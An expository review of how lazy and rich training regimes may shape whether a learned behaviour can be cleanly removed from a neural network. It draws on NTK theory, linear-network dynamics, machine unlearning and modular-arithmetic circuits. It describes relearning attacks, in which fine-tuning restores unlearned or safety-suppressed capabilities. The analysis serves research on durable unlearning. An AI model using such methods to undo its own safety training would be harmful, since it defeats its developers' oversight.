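# Does the way a neural network was trained determine how removable a learned behaviour is?

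## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of training examples. The people who run a network sometimes want to remove something it has learned, such as one person's records, an outdated fact, a dangerous skill, or a tendency to go along with harmful requests. Training a new large model without the unwanted material is very expensive, so they usually modify the existing one. Further training can bring the removed behaviour back, even when the new data have little to do with it.

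One possible explanation lies in how the network learned the behaviour in the first place. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network keeps more or less the internal features it started with. In the rich regime, which some papers call "active" or "feature learning", the network builds new features to suit the task. A conjecture connects this difference to the durability of removal through four links:

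1. The training regime shapes how the network stores a behaviour, in a few components or spread over many.
2. The form of storage shapes how cleanly someone can remove the behaviour, meaning with how little harm to everything else.
3. A clean removal leaves little of the behaviour behind inside the network.
4. When little remains, further training is slow to bring the behaviour back.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A network in the rich regime may build one compact feature and still spread it over every neuron. A behaviour may depend on a handful of neurons that also serve other functions, so removing them damages those functions too. Later layers may stop using a feature that earlier layers still compute, so the behaviour disappears cleanly while nearly all of the computation behind it remains. A network with no trace of a behaviour may still pick it up very quickly, because everything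 else it has learned makes the behaviour easy to learn. Few studies examine the whole chain. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), for example, compares how well removal works on saved copies of a network from earlier and later in training. This connects training history to removal but doesn't establish what role storage plays.

### Lazy, rich and mixed training

Write θ for a network's weights, θ₀ for their values when training starts, and f(θ, x) for the output on an input x. In the lazy regime the following approximation holds throughout training:

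f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how much the output on x would change for a small change in each weight. Because the approximation uses the gradient at the starting point, this list stays the same throughout training. Its entries act as fixed features, and training changes only how much each one contributes. The output is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. Any smooth model behaves this way for its first few steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses "lazy" for the less expected case in which the approximation stays good until training stops.

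A second quantity follows from the same gradients. Suppose training takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the loss on a single example x′. The weights move along ∇f(θ, x′), so the output on some other input x changes by roughly −η · K(x, x′) · ℓ′. Here ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′, and

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ, x) · ∇f(θ, x′)

This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. If K is large between an example to be forgotten and an example to be kept, training that changes the output on one also changes the output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, under their scaling of the weights, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers.

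*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines learning as lazy when the NTK is constant and rich when it is not. By that definition almost every real network is rich, so it is more useful to treat richness as a matter of degree. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues that requiring stable and useful updates in a wide network leaves only one free choice, which is how much the hidden features move. Behaviour changes smoothly from lazy to fully rich at any finite width, and there is a sharp break between the two only at infinite width.

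The simplest way to make training lazier or richer is to rescale the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a large factor α, a tiny change in the weights produces a large change in the output. The weights then need to move only a short distance to fit the data, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. For a model whose output starts at zero, Chizat and colleagues prove that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and that the gap between the real output and its linear approximation shrinks at the same rate. Many later papers instead use a factor that increases as training becomes richer. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) divides the output by a quantity proportional to γ₀, so that γ₀ near 0 gives lazy training and γ₀ = 1 gives rich training.

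Other settings have a similar effect:

| Setting | Towards lazy | Towards rich |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Large | Small |
| Output scale | Large α, small γ₀ | Small α, large γ₀ |
| Width | Wider, under the default scaling | Narrower, or wider with the output scaled down |
| Learning rate | Small | Large |
| Training time | Short | Long, especially with weight decay |

Weight decay is a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that whether a very wide network is lazy depends on how fast the final-layer weights shrink as width grows. An infinitely wide network is lazy if these weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, but it keeps learning features if they shrink as one over the width. Being big therefore does not by itself make a network lazy, though people often assume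 it does.

The regime is also a property of a training run more than of a network. A language model may learn its features richly in pretraining and then change almost linearly in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts it to a purpose. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence of near-linear fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, θ₀ means the pretrained weights. The run that removes a behaviour and the run that brings it back also have their own regimes, so a claim that "lazy" models are easier or harder to clean is ambiguous unless one knows which run was lazy. One also cannot infer the regime from a model's performance. In one experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), networks at five levels of richness had nearly identical test accuracy, and ranking them by how far their weights had moved sometimes gave the wrong order.

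In the mixed regime, a single network is lazy in some directions of the function it has learned and rich in others. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) derive this for two-layer linear networks in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*. Weak directions stay lazy, and a direction becomes rich once its strength passes a threshold set by the network's width and initial weights.

### Grokking

Because long training favours the rich regime, a network can start lazy and end rich. This shift is one proposed explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described it in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets, where accuracy on unseen examples could climb from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition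 from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first finds the best solution its initial features allow, which fits the training set but generalises poorly, and then slowly learns features that generalise. On this account, the delay appears when the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough to permit generalisation but too small to produce it immediately.

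Grokking is not the same as rich training, because a network that trains in the rich regime from the start may learn the same features without delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move out of the lazy regime, while Kumar and colleagues give examples of grokking without weight decay. If a study compares a network before and after grokking, the features, the length of training and the test accuracy all differ, and any of these could affect how removable a behaviour is.

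### Localised and diffuse storage

A behaviour is localised if it depends on few components and diffuse if it depends on many, so the classification depends on what counts as a component. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and some behaviour depends on the sum of their activations, with each contributing about equally. Deleting one neuron removes about a thousandth of the signal. But the sum corresponds to a single direction in the 1,000-dimensional space of activations, and subtracting the activity along that direction removes the signal entirely. The behaviour is therefore as diffuse as possible if the components are neurons, but perfectly localised if they are directions.

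Lazy networks show the same ambiguity. Jacot and colleagues note that as layers widen, each individual activation changes less, but the collective change remains significant. Storage is therefore diffuse over neurons. But a lazy network's weights can move only along combinations of the initial gradients of its training examples, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The weights of a single-output network with a million weights and 500 training examples therefore move within a space of at most 500 dimensions, although each direction in that space may involve nearly every weight.

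Rich training seems more likely to produce localised storage, but whether storage counts as localised again depends on the unit. Simon and colleagues describe groups of neurons that specialise in different features of the data, which would be localisation by neuron. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that, on a simple logical task, hidden activity is low-dimensional in rich networks and high-dimensional in lazy ones. This is localisation by direction, and every neuron could still take part. For networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), the natural unit is often a frequency, because such networks can represent numbers as waves. The unit matters in practice because a method that deletes neurons can exploit only localisation by neuron.

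### Ways of changing a trained model

Unlearning methods divide the training data into a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. Some methods train the model to do badly on the forget set, or train it on random labels for those examples. SCRUB, introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), trains a copy of the original model in alternating phases, pushing its outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set.

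Model editing is narrower: it changes a particular association, such as who runs a company, and usually replaces it with another. Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of acceptable conduct so that it declines harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to comply may well remain. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of "unlearning" for language models, reserves the word for methods that approximate retraining without the forget set. By that definition, a method that deliberately preserves a capability the model learned from the forget set counts as suppression, editing or alignment.

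The target can also be unclear. If the forget set contains 100 insulting messages, someone might want the model that would have resulted from training without those messages, or from training without any insults at all. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls the first aim "untraining" and the second "unlearning". The two models can differ greatly, since a model trained without those 100 messages could still have learned to insult people from thousands of others.

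Suppression means that a model no longer shows a behaviour but can quickly recover it. Removal means that the model would have to relearn the behaviour as if it were new. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make a related but different distinction, in which removal concerns the influence of training data on a model's parameters and suppression concerns what appears in its outputs. They stress that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database, because the weights hold no self-contained item to find and erase.

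### Disappearance, damage and return

Studies often merge three outcomes that need separate measurements. The first is how far the behaviour disappears immediately after the intervention, which researchers usually measure as accuracy on the forget set. The second is collateral damage, the loss of performance on things the model was meant to keep. This damage can be severe even when the behaviour disappears. One method tested in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reduced accuracy on the unwanted class to zero but left accuracy on the other classes at about 28%. The third outcome is whether the behaviour comes back, which good scores on the first two do not show. *UNO* (2025), which examines unlearning in image generators, concludes that a model's behaviour just after unlearning is not enough to predict how well it will resist relearning.

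The standard test of whether a removed behaviour returns is a relearning attack. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues) fine-tunes the unlearned model on the retain set, either alone or with a small part of the forget set, and then measures accuracy on held-out forget-set examples. Recovery on these examples is informative because the attack did not train the model on them. Other versions count the training passes needed to reach a given accuracy. *DETER* (2026) uses the term "tamper resistance" for how well the effect of unlearning survives this kind of adversarial fine-tuning.

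All of these measurements need something to compare against. The usual standard is the retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Zero accuracy on the forget set is usually the wrong target, because a network that never saw a particular photograph of an aeroplane may still recognise it, having seen other aeroplanes. When Siddiqui and colleagues left out a set of unusual aeroplane images, the retrained model still classified about half of them correctly. An unlearned model that scored zero on those images would behave differently from a model that had never seen them. Kurmanji and colleagues note that unusually poor performance on an example can also reveal that someone removed it.

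The correct score can be zero, as when the forget set is an entire class of images and the retrained model never learns that the class exists. Even then, a matching score is weak evidence of forgetting, because two models can compute identical outputs in different ways. For example, one can apply any reversible transformation to a network's hidden features and undo it in the final layer without changing any output. Yong and colleagues therefore compare hidden features as well, using ten retrained models instead of one so that ordinary variation between training runs does not count as a failure to forget. But a reversible transformation also changes the hidden features without adding or removing knowledge, so a mismatch in them need not mean that the old knowledge survives. This is a good reason to run a relearning attack too.

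Using the retrained model as the baseline changes what counts as collateral damage. If a model acquired a useful skill only from the forget set, the retrained model lacks that skill, and a faithful unlearning method should remove it too. Matching the baseline can also require adding features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that deleting an arbitrarily small amount of data can lead retraining to a feature that the original model never learned, which erasure alone would not produce.

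Whether relearning counts as "slow" also depends on a comparison with the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues run the same attack on the unlearned and retrained models, and require that the unlearned model regain no more accuracy than the retrained model gains. If both models learn the behaviour quickly, it was easy to learn, and its return in the unlearned model is not evidence of a remnant.

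Retraining is a poor standard for some purposes. When the forget set consists of biased labels, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on it, whatever a retrained model's error would be. For a dangerous capability, a model retrained without a few listed documents may remain dangerous, because it can generalise from the remaining data. The more common obstacle is that hardly anyone has the resources to retrain a large language model for each removal request. For classifiers, Kurmanji and colleagues estimate the error a retrained model would have on the forget set without retraining, by measuring the unlearned model's error on fresh examples of the same kind. For a broad capability in a language model, deciding which examples are "of the same kind" is much harder. Without a baseline, a capability that recovers quickly may have been incompletely removed, or the model may have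 learned it afresh.

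## What theory predicts about storage, removal and relearning

Mathematicians can work out exactly how some very simple networks train, which makes these networks a good place to look for a connection between the training regime and how a network stores what it learns. The theorems mostly concern this connection. The papers that prove them do not test unlearning methods, so any prediction about removal or relearning has to come from applying their equations to the removal of a learned behaviour.

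### Starting weights and compact solutions

In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own separate path to the output. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a version with two weights per input, uᵢ and vᵢ:

f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the weights start at the same value α, so every βᵢ starts at zero. The function is as simple as ordinary linear regression, but training adjusts u and v instead of β directly, which changes the solution it reaches. When there are more inputs than training examples, many choices of β fit the data perfectly, and α determines which one the network reaches.

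This happens because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight's current size. Small weights grow exponentially, so the weight on the input most strongly related to the target becomes large before the others have grown much. Large weights need to change by only a small percentage to fit the data, so every input that helps predict the target contributes to the fit.

Woodworth and colleagues make this precise for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training reaches zero error, it ends at the β that fits the data with the smallest value of

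Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. When α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small, so training favours the solution with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|, so as α approaches zero, training comes to favour the solution with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which tends to have few non-zero weights.

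Suppose the network trains on a single example, x = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), with target y = 2. The L1 solution is β = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which uses only the first input. The L2 solution is β = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which uses all five. Both output 2. Setting the first weight to zero reduces the output to 0 for the L1 solution, but only to 1 for the L2 solution.

With one training example, the theorem also gives the solution at intermediate scales: βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), where ν is set so that the output is 2.

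| Starting scale α | First weight | Each other weight | Output after zeroing the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Approaching zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The compact solution appears fairly easily here because the first input is twice as large as the others. If the first input were 1.1 instead of 2, α would have to be about half a trillionth for zeroing the first weight to reduce the output to 0.04. If all five inputs were equal, the five weights would stay equal at every α. So rich training leads to compact storage only to the extent that the data favour a compact solution.

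Woodworth and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in general. A moderately large α is enough to get very close to the L2 solution, whereas their guarantee for the L1 solution requires an exponentially small α. In diagonal networks with three or more layers, the two limits stay the same, but approaching the L1 solution no longer requires an exponentially small α.

Most practical networks probably fall somewhere in between. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with nonlinear networks, standard starting weights put the networks close to the edge of the lazy regime. On handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden neurons had a test error of about 1.4% when its starting weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times the standard size. All of these networks fitted their training sets perfectly. The experiments confirm that the transition occurs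 in nonlinear networks, but they don't show that behaviours become more compact, because they measured generalisation rather than storage.

The same network can also switch from one solution to the other during a single run. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses training with weight decay from large starting weights and finds a form of grokking. The network first fits the data with a dense solution. After a time of about 2 log(α)/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, it moves quite suddenly to a sparse solution that generalises. In the five-input example, zeroing the first weight would remove about half of the output before the switch and nearly all of it after.

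### Two networks with the same function

So far the regime has affected removal by changing β, but it can also matter when β is identical. Suppose the network above also trains on a second example that its owner wants to keep, x′ = (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) with target 0. Of all the β that fit both examples, only β = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the smallest norm, whichever norm one uses, so lazy and rich training now produce the same function.

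The owner then tries to remove the response to x by training the output on x down to 0, without using x′. In the lazy network, this training changes β in proportion to x, giving (0.5, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The output on x is now 0, but the output on x′ falls from 0 to −1. In the rich network with α = 0.01, the output on x′ changes by only about 0.007.

The two networks differ in u and v. In the rich network, only the first input's u is large, so a training step mostly changes β₁, and x′ doesn't use the first input. In the lazy network, all the weights are large and about equally easy to change. Its neural tangent kernel is proportional to x · x′, which is well above zero here. This supports the second link, that compact storage permits cleaner removal. However, inspecting only the effective weights β would not reveal that the networks stored the behaviour differently.

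However, lazy training allows exact removal in some models that stay linear. The damage to x′ comes from training on x alone, so an owner who still has x′ can train on both instead.

### A threshold for each direction

Most networks don't have a separate path for each input. Tu and colleagues analyse the ordinary two-layer linear network, in which a matrix W₁ maps the input to a hidden layer of width w, and a matrix W₂ maps that layer to the output. Together the two layers compute A = W₂W₁. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each of which maps one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength called its singular value, s.

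If the starting weights are random with variance σ², and the hidden layer is wide, then A changes approximately as follows:

dA/dt ≈ −η [√(AAᵀ + σ⁴w²I) ∇C(A) + ∇C(A) √(AᵀA + σ⁴w²I)]

Here η is the learning rate, C(A) is the loss, ∇C(A) is its gradient and I is the identity matrix. Tu and colleagues call this equation self-consistent because the change in A depends only on A, so one doesn't need to track the two layers separately. Along a single direction, it says that s changes at a speed of

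2η√(s² + σ⁴w²)

times the slope of the loss. The quantity σ²w is the threshold between lazy and rich directions. If s is far below it, the speed is about 2ησ²w regardless of s, as in an ordinary linear model. If s is far above it, the speed is about 2ηs, so a rich direction learns faster the stronger it gets.

The threshold is 0.01 for a hidden layer with a width of 1,000 and a starting variance of 0.00001, and 100 for one with a width of 10,000 and a variance of 0.01. The variance is commonly set to one over the width, which gives a threshold of 1 at every width. A network with a threshold of 1 and singular values of 20, 5 and 0.1 is rich in two directions and lazy in the third.

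Two behaviours in the same network can therefore be in different regimes, and the regime of each can change over time, so it is often a mistake to assign one regime to the whole network. In a wide network every direction starts out lazy because the initial singular values are well below the threshold, and only some directions later cross it and speed up. The regime also depends on the task, since the same width and starting variance can produce lazy learning of a weak pattern and rich learning of a strong one. A rare fact that adds only a weak direction could be lazy even if training was rich for almost everything else, and the network's average richness would then be a poor guide to how removable that fact is.

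Tu and colleagues apply the equation to recovering a simple matrix, one with only a few non-zero singular values, from a noisy copy. In the lazy case, the network learns all directions at the same rate, so it fits the noise along with the signal and never recovers the original. When the threshold is low enough, the signal directions cross it and converge while the noise directions have barely moved. In a simulation with five signal directions, the five largest singular values sped up as they crossed the threshold and converged before the rest. At the point of lowest test error, networks in the rich region had about the right number of directions and networks in the lazy region had too many. This result shows localisation by direction, but doesn't show whether the signal is localised in particular neurons. The localisation also depends on when training stops, because the rich network eventually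 fits the noise as well.

For each direction, the threshold also controls the angle between the pattern of hidden activity that the first layer writes to and the pattern that the second layer reads from. The cosine of this angle is about s/√(s² + σ⁴w²). With s = 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the cosine is almost 1, so the layers use nearly the same pattern. With a threshold of 100, it is 0.01, so the patterns are nearly perpendicular.

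### How fast a removed direction returns

The following illustration applies Tu and colleagues' update rule to relearning and does not appear in their paper. The self-consistent equation assumes that ordinary training produced both layers, so it can't describe a network after someone has edited one of them. A more general form of the update, from which they derive it, keeps the layers separate:

dA/dt = −η [W₂W₂ᵀ ∇C(A) + ∇C(A) W₁ᵀW₁]

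The speed of learning along one direction is the sum of contributions from the output layer and the input layer. Before an edit, each layer contributes about √(s² + σ⁴w²). All speeds below are for η = 1 and are factors that multiply the slope of the loss.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and a behaviour consists of one direction with a learned strength of 1. At the start of training, s is about 0 and each layer contributes 0.01, so learning begins at a speed of 0.02. By the end, each layer contributes about 1. Zeroing the output layer's part in the behaviour removes the output completely, but the input layer still contributes about 1. Relearning therefore starts at a speed of about 1, roughly 50 times the original starting speed.

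Suppose instead that gradient flow returns the whole direction to zero. Gradient flow never changes the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, so each layer's contribution also returns to about 0.01. Relearning then starts at about 0.02, the same as for a network that had never learned the behaviour.

With a threshold of 100, each layer contributes about 100 to the learning speed before and after learning, so the speed stays at about 200. Zeroing the output layer's part reduces the speed to about 100, so relearning is slower than first learning.

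| State of the direction | Starting speed, threshold 0.01 (rich) | Starting speed, threshold 100 (lazy) |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | 0.02 | 200 |
| Gradient flow took it back to zero | 0.02 | 200 |
| Output layer's part zeroed | 1 | 100 |
| Both layers' parts zeroed | 0 | 0 |

A network with a speed of 200 needs a much smaller learning rate to train stably, which cancels most of the 100-fold difference in relearning speed between the lazy and rich networks in the table. The useful comparison is between a network's relearning and its own first learning, for the same reason that relearning attacks need a retrained baseline.

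The factor of 50 also applies only at the start. When the rich network first learns the direction, its learning speeds up as the direction grows, so the edited network's advantage shrinks. With the loss ½(s − 1)², the direction regains a tenth of its strength about 15 times faster than it first reached that level. Regaining nine tenths takes 1.5 units of time, compared with 3.7 the first time, so it is only 2.5 times faster. The two networks would look very different after an attack of a few steps, but fairly similar after a long one.

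A behaviour acquired through rich learning can therefore be easy to remove and quick to relearn. This is a problem for the third link, which depends on a clean removal leaving little behind. The removal is clean in that one edit removes the output and leaves the other directions unchanged, but half of the learned structure remains, and that half was barely present before training.

Partial removal by training has a similar effect. If gradient flow stops when the direction still has a tenth of its strength, relearning in the rich network starts at a speed of about 0.2, ten times the original. A remnant this weak might not affect the model's accuracy, particularly if the model is a classifier whose answer depends only on which output is largest.

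In the extreme case in the table's last row, both layers' parts are zero, so neither layer receives any gradient along that direction and gradient flow can't restart. *From Lazy to Rich*, by Dominé and colleagues, describes a related problem in reversal learning, where a network has to learn the opposite of an earlier association. If the two layers are exactly balanced, so that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, the network should in theory get stuck at zero on the way. In simulations it escapes because of rounding errors, but extremely slowly. If the layers are unbalanced, reversal always succeeds. Editing one layer creates this kind of imbalance, while gradient flow preserves whatever balance the network had.

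These numbers are exact for a network with only one direction. When other strong directions remain, the error in Tu and colleagues' approximation can be as large as the threshold, so the speed of 0.02 after gradient flow is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### What the hidden layer contributes to relearning

When a relearning attack uses few or unrelated examples, the danger depends on how the model generalises from them as well as on how fast it relearns. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study a situation that resembles relearning, though unlearning is not their subject. They pretrain a diagonal network, reset its output weights so that the network outputs zero, keep the hidden weights, and then fine-tune it on a second task.

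They prove that fine-tuning also ends at the solution with the smallest penalty, but each input now has its own penalty, which can depend on pretraining. If the starting weights were small and of similar size in both layers, inputs that mattered in pretraining have low penalties in fine-tuning. If the starting weights were very large, every input has the same penalty and pretraining has no effect on what the network learns next.

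In the five-input example, suppose a rich network has learned β = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and someone resets its output weights to zero. An attacker then trains it on one new example, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with target 1, which treats all five inputs alike. A fresh network would give each input a weight of 0.2 and output 1.2 on the original input (2, 1, 1, 1, 1). The reset network puts nearly all the weight back on the first input, because the first hidden weight is still large. It outputs almost exactly 2 on the original input, so the old behaviour has returned even though the new example did not favour the first input. A lazy network would output about 1.2 after the same reset and training, like the fresh one.

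On this account, the conjecture is partly backwards. The lazy network spreads the behaviour over more weights, which makes it harder to remove by cutting weights, but resetting the output layer leaves less of a trace of it in the hidden layer.

But rich training does not always leave such a trace. Anguita and colleagues find that the trace also depends on the relative size of the two layers at the start of pretraining. If the output weights start out much larger than the hidden weights, the hidden weights remain comparatively small even after pretraining. Resetting the output layer then removes most of what the network learned, and later training is rich but nearly independent of pretraining. They also prove that fine-tuning cannot have both the strongest possible preference for sparse solutions and the strongest possible dependence on pretraining.

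Their experiments on a larger network agree with some of this. They pretrained a ResNet image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random splits. Larger starting weights throughout the network led to worse generalisation in fine-tuning, as the theory predicts if lazier pretraining leaves fewer reusable features. But the two classes were new to the network, so the experiments don't show whether it would recover a deliberately removed class in the same way.

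### Features that disappear during training

Long training usually moves a network towards the rich regime, but the reverse can happen. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a nonlinear two-layer network that learns a useful feature early and then gradually loses it. The paper calls this "feature unlearning", although the loss is not deliberate.

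The target in their model depends on the input only through a single direction. They follow two quantities, R and a. R measures how closely the first-layer weights align with the target direction, from 0 for no alignment to 1 for perfect alignment. The second-layer weights all start at the same positive value, and a is their size. In the limit of a very wide network trained on fresh data at every step, the two change according to

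dR/dt = ½a(1 − R²)[2S′(R) − aT′(R)]

da/dt = S(R) − aT(R)

*S* depends on how well the shape of the network's nonlinearity matches the target's, while *T* depends only on the network's nonlinearity. *R* starts at zero and rises quickly while *a* hardly changes. Both then drift slowly along a curve on which the fast changes to *R* cancel out. The direction of the drift determines whether the network settles with a lasting alignment or moves towards *R* = 0 while *a* grows without limit.

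In the second outcome, the product R · a approaches the value needed to fit the linear part of the target. The quadratic and higher parts of the network's output depend on higher powers of R, so they fade. This can reduce the loss. For example, if the network's nonlinearity has a quadratic part with the wrong sign, aligning with the target direction helps fit the linear part but adds a quadratic error. Weak alignment combined with large output weights still fits the linear part but avoids this error. The loss falls throughout and levels off at the value a lazy network would reach.

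Imai and colleagues prove that the alignment R shrinks slowly, as a power of training time. In their two simulated cases the powers are close to −1/4 and −1/3, so halving R takes about 16 or 8 times as much training. Feature unlearning requires both a mismatch between the network's and the target's nonlinearities, such as a low-order component that only the network has, and large enough initial second-layer weights. Smaller initial weights can prevent it. When Imai and colleagues trained networks of 500 and 1,000 hidden neurons for up to 10,000 steps, alignment declined and the second-layer weights grew as the theory describes.

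For the first link, this means storage can become more diffuse while performance improves. Early in training, each neuron is clearly aligned with the target direction. Later, each is only faintly aligned, and the network recovers the linear part of the target by adding up many faint signals with large weights. Two saved copies from the same run could therefore store the surviving part of a behaviour quite differently, and the later copy would be the lazier one. Imai and colleagues do not examine whether more diffuse storage makes the behaviour harder to remove.

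### Limits of linear and two-layer models

Diagonal networks make removal look easier than it is likely to be in practice. Each input has its own path through the network, so zeroing one weight can't affect a behaviour that depends on other inputs. In larger networks, behaviours often share neurons.

Rich learning is also very limited in linear networks. They can strengthen some directions before others and align their layers, but they can't build features that are nonlinear functions of the input. Modular addition requires such features, and recognising a harmful request presumably does too. Tu and colleagues leave open whether nonlinear networks have mixed regimes at all. If they do, it isn't obvious what would cross a threshold in place of the singular values.

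Predictions from linear networks about which layer to edit, or which layer will hold the remnant, may not carry over to nonlinear networks. In a linear network with equally many inputs and outputs, a large imbalance between the layers produces lazy training whichever layer has the larger weights. Dominé and colleagues note that this symmetry should fail in nonlinear networks, where larger weights in the second layer can instead lead to rapid rich learning.

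A two-layer network has few places where a remnant could remain. A language model has dozens of layers, so an edit to one could leave usable structure both before and after it. Depth also changes the training dynamics. Woodworth and colleagues' result for three or more layers suggests that deep networks may reach compact solutions at much more ordinary starting scales than the two-layer formula implies.

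The calculations also depend on the training procedure. Relearning returns to its original speed after gradient flow only because the difference between the layers stays constant, which is not true of the methods people use to train large models. Weight decay steadily shrinks the difference, which would lower the effective threshold and might make a fully reversed direction slower to relearn than it was to learn at first. Adaptive optimisers, which give each weight its own step size, don't keep the difference constant either. For these methods, the two-layer equations don't determine how much faster a removed behaviour would be relearned than it was first learned, so this has to be measured in experiments.

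## What networks trained on modular arithmetic store, and what can be cut out

A linear network cannot do modular addition, but the task is small enough that researchers can work out almost everything a trained network does. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output the remainder after dividing a + b by p. If p = 113, a common choice, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Researchers usually train on a random portion of them and test on the rest. Each number has its own input, so the network starts with no information about which numbers are close together.

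A grokking network first memorises its training sums, then learns a rule that also works for new ones, and for part of training it does both at once. The task is useful for studying removal because researchers know what each kind of storage looks like and can try to cut out one while keeping the other.

### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a small transformer learns. A transformer is the kind of network behind language models, and this one had a single layer with 512 neurons. It adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

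1. For a frequency k, the network places each number a at the angle 2πka/p and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, 2πk(a + b)/p. This uses the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
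4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Take p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1, each number lies a seventh of a turn further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at about 257° and 4 is at about 206°. The angles add up to 463°, or 103° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. With p = 7 there are three distinct frequencies, and they score the candidate answers as follows:

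| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each of the three frequencies is enough on its own to rank the correct answer first, and together they widen its lead over the next answer. Removing one frequency reduces the lead from 3.5 to 1.6, and removing two reduces it to 0.38. The network stops ranking the correct answer first only when all three are removed.

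With p = 113, a single frequency is much less reliable, because the closest wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, and a small error can make one of them score highest. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the strongest wrong answer scores about 2.6.

### Finding the circuit and cutting it

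Nanda and colleagues trained the network with strong weight decay on 30% of the sums. It soon fitted the training set, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. They then analysed the network's weights and activations with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The same few frequencies appeared at every stage.

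To check that the network depended on these five frequencies, they deleted different frequencies from its outputs. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was left over from memorisation. The detailed results are reported as losses, which can rise without any change in accuracy. For example, in an ideal circuit, losing one frequency would make the network less confident but leave every answer correct.

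They also made a cut further inside the network. The final step uses only ten directions in the space of 512 neuron activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of five frequencies. Subtracting the activity along those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss.

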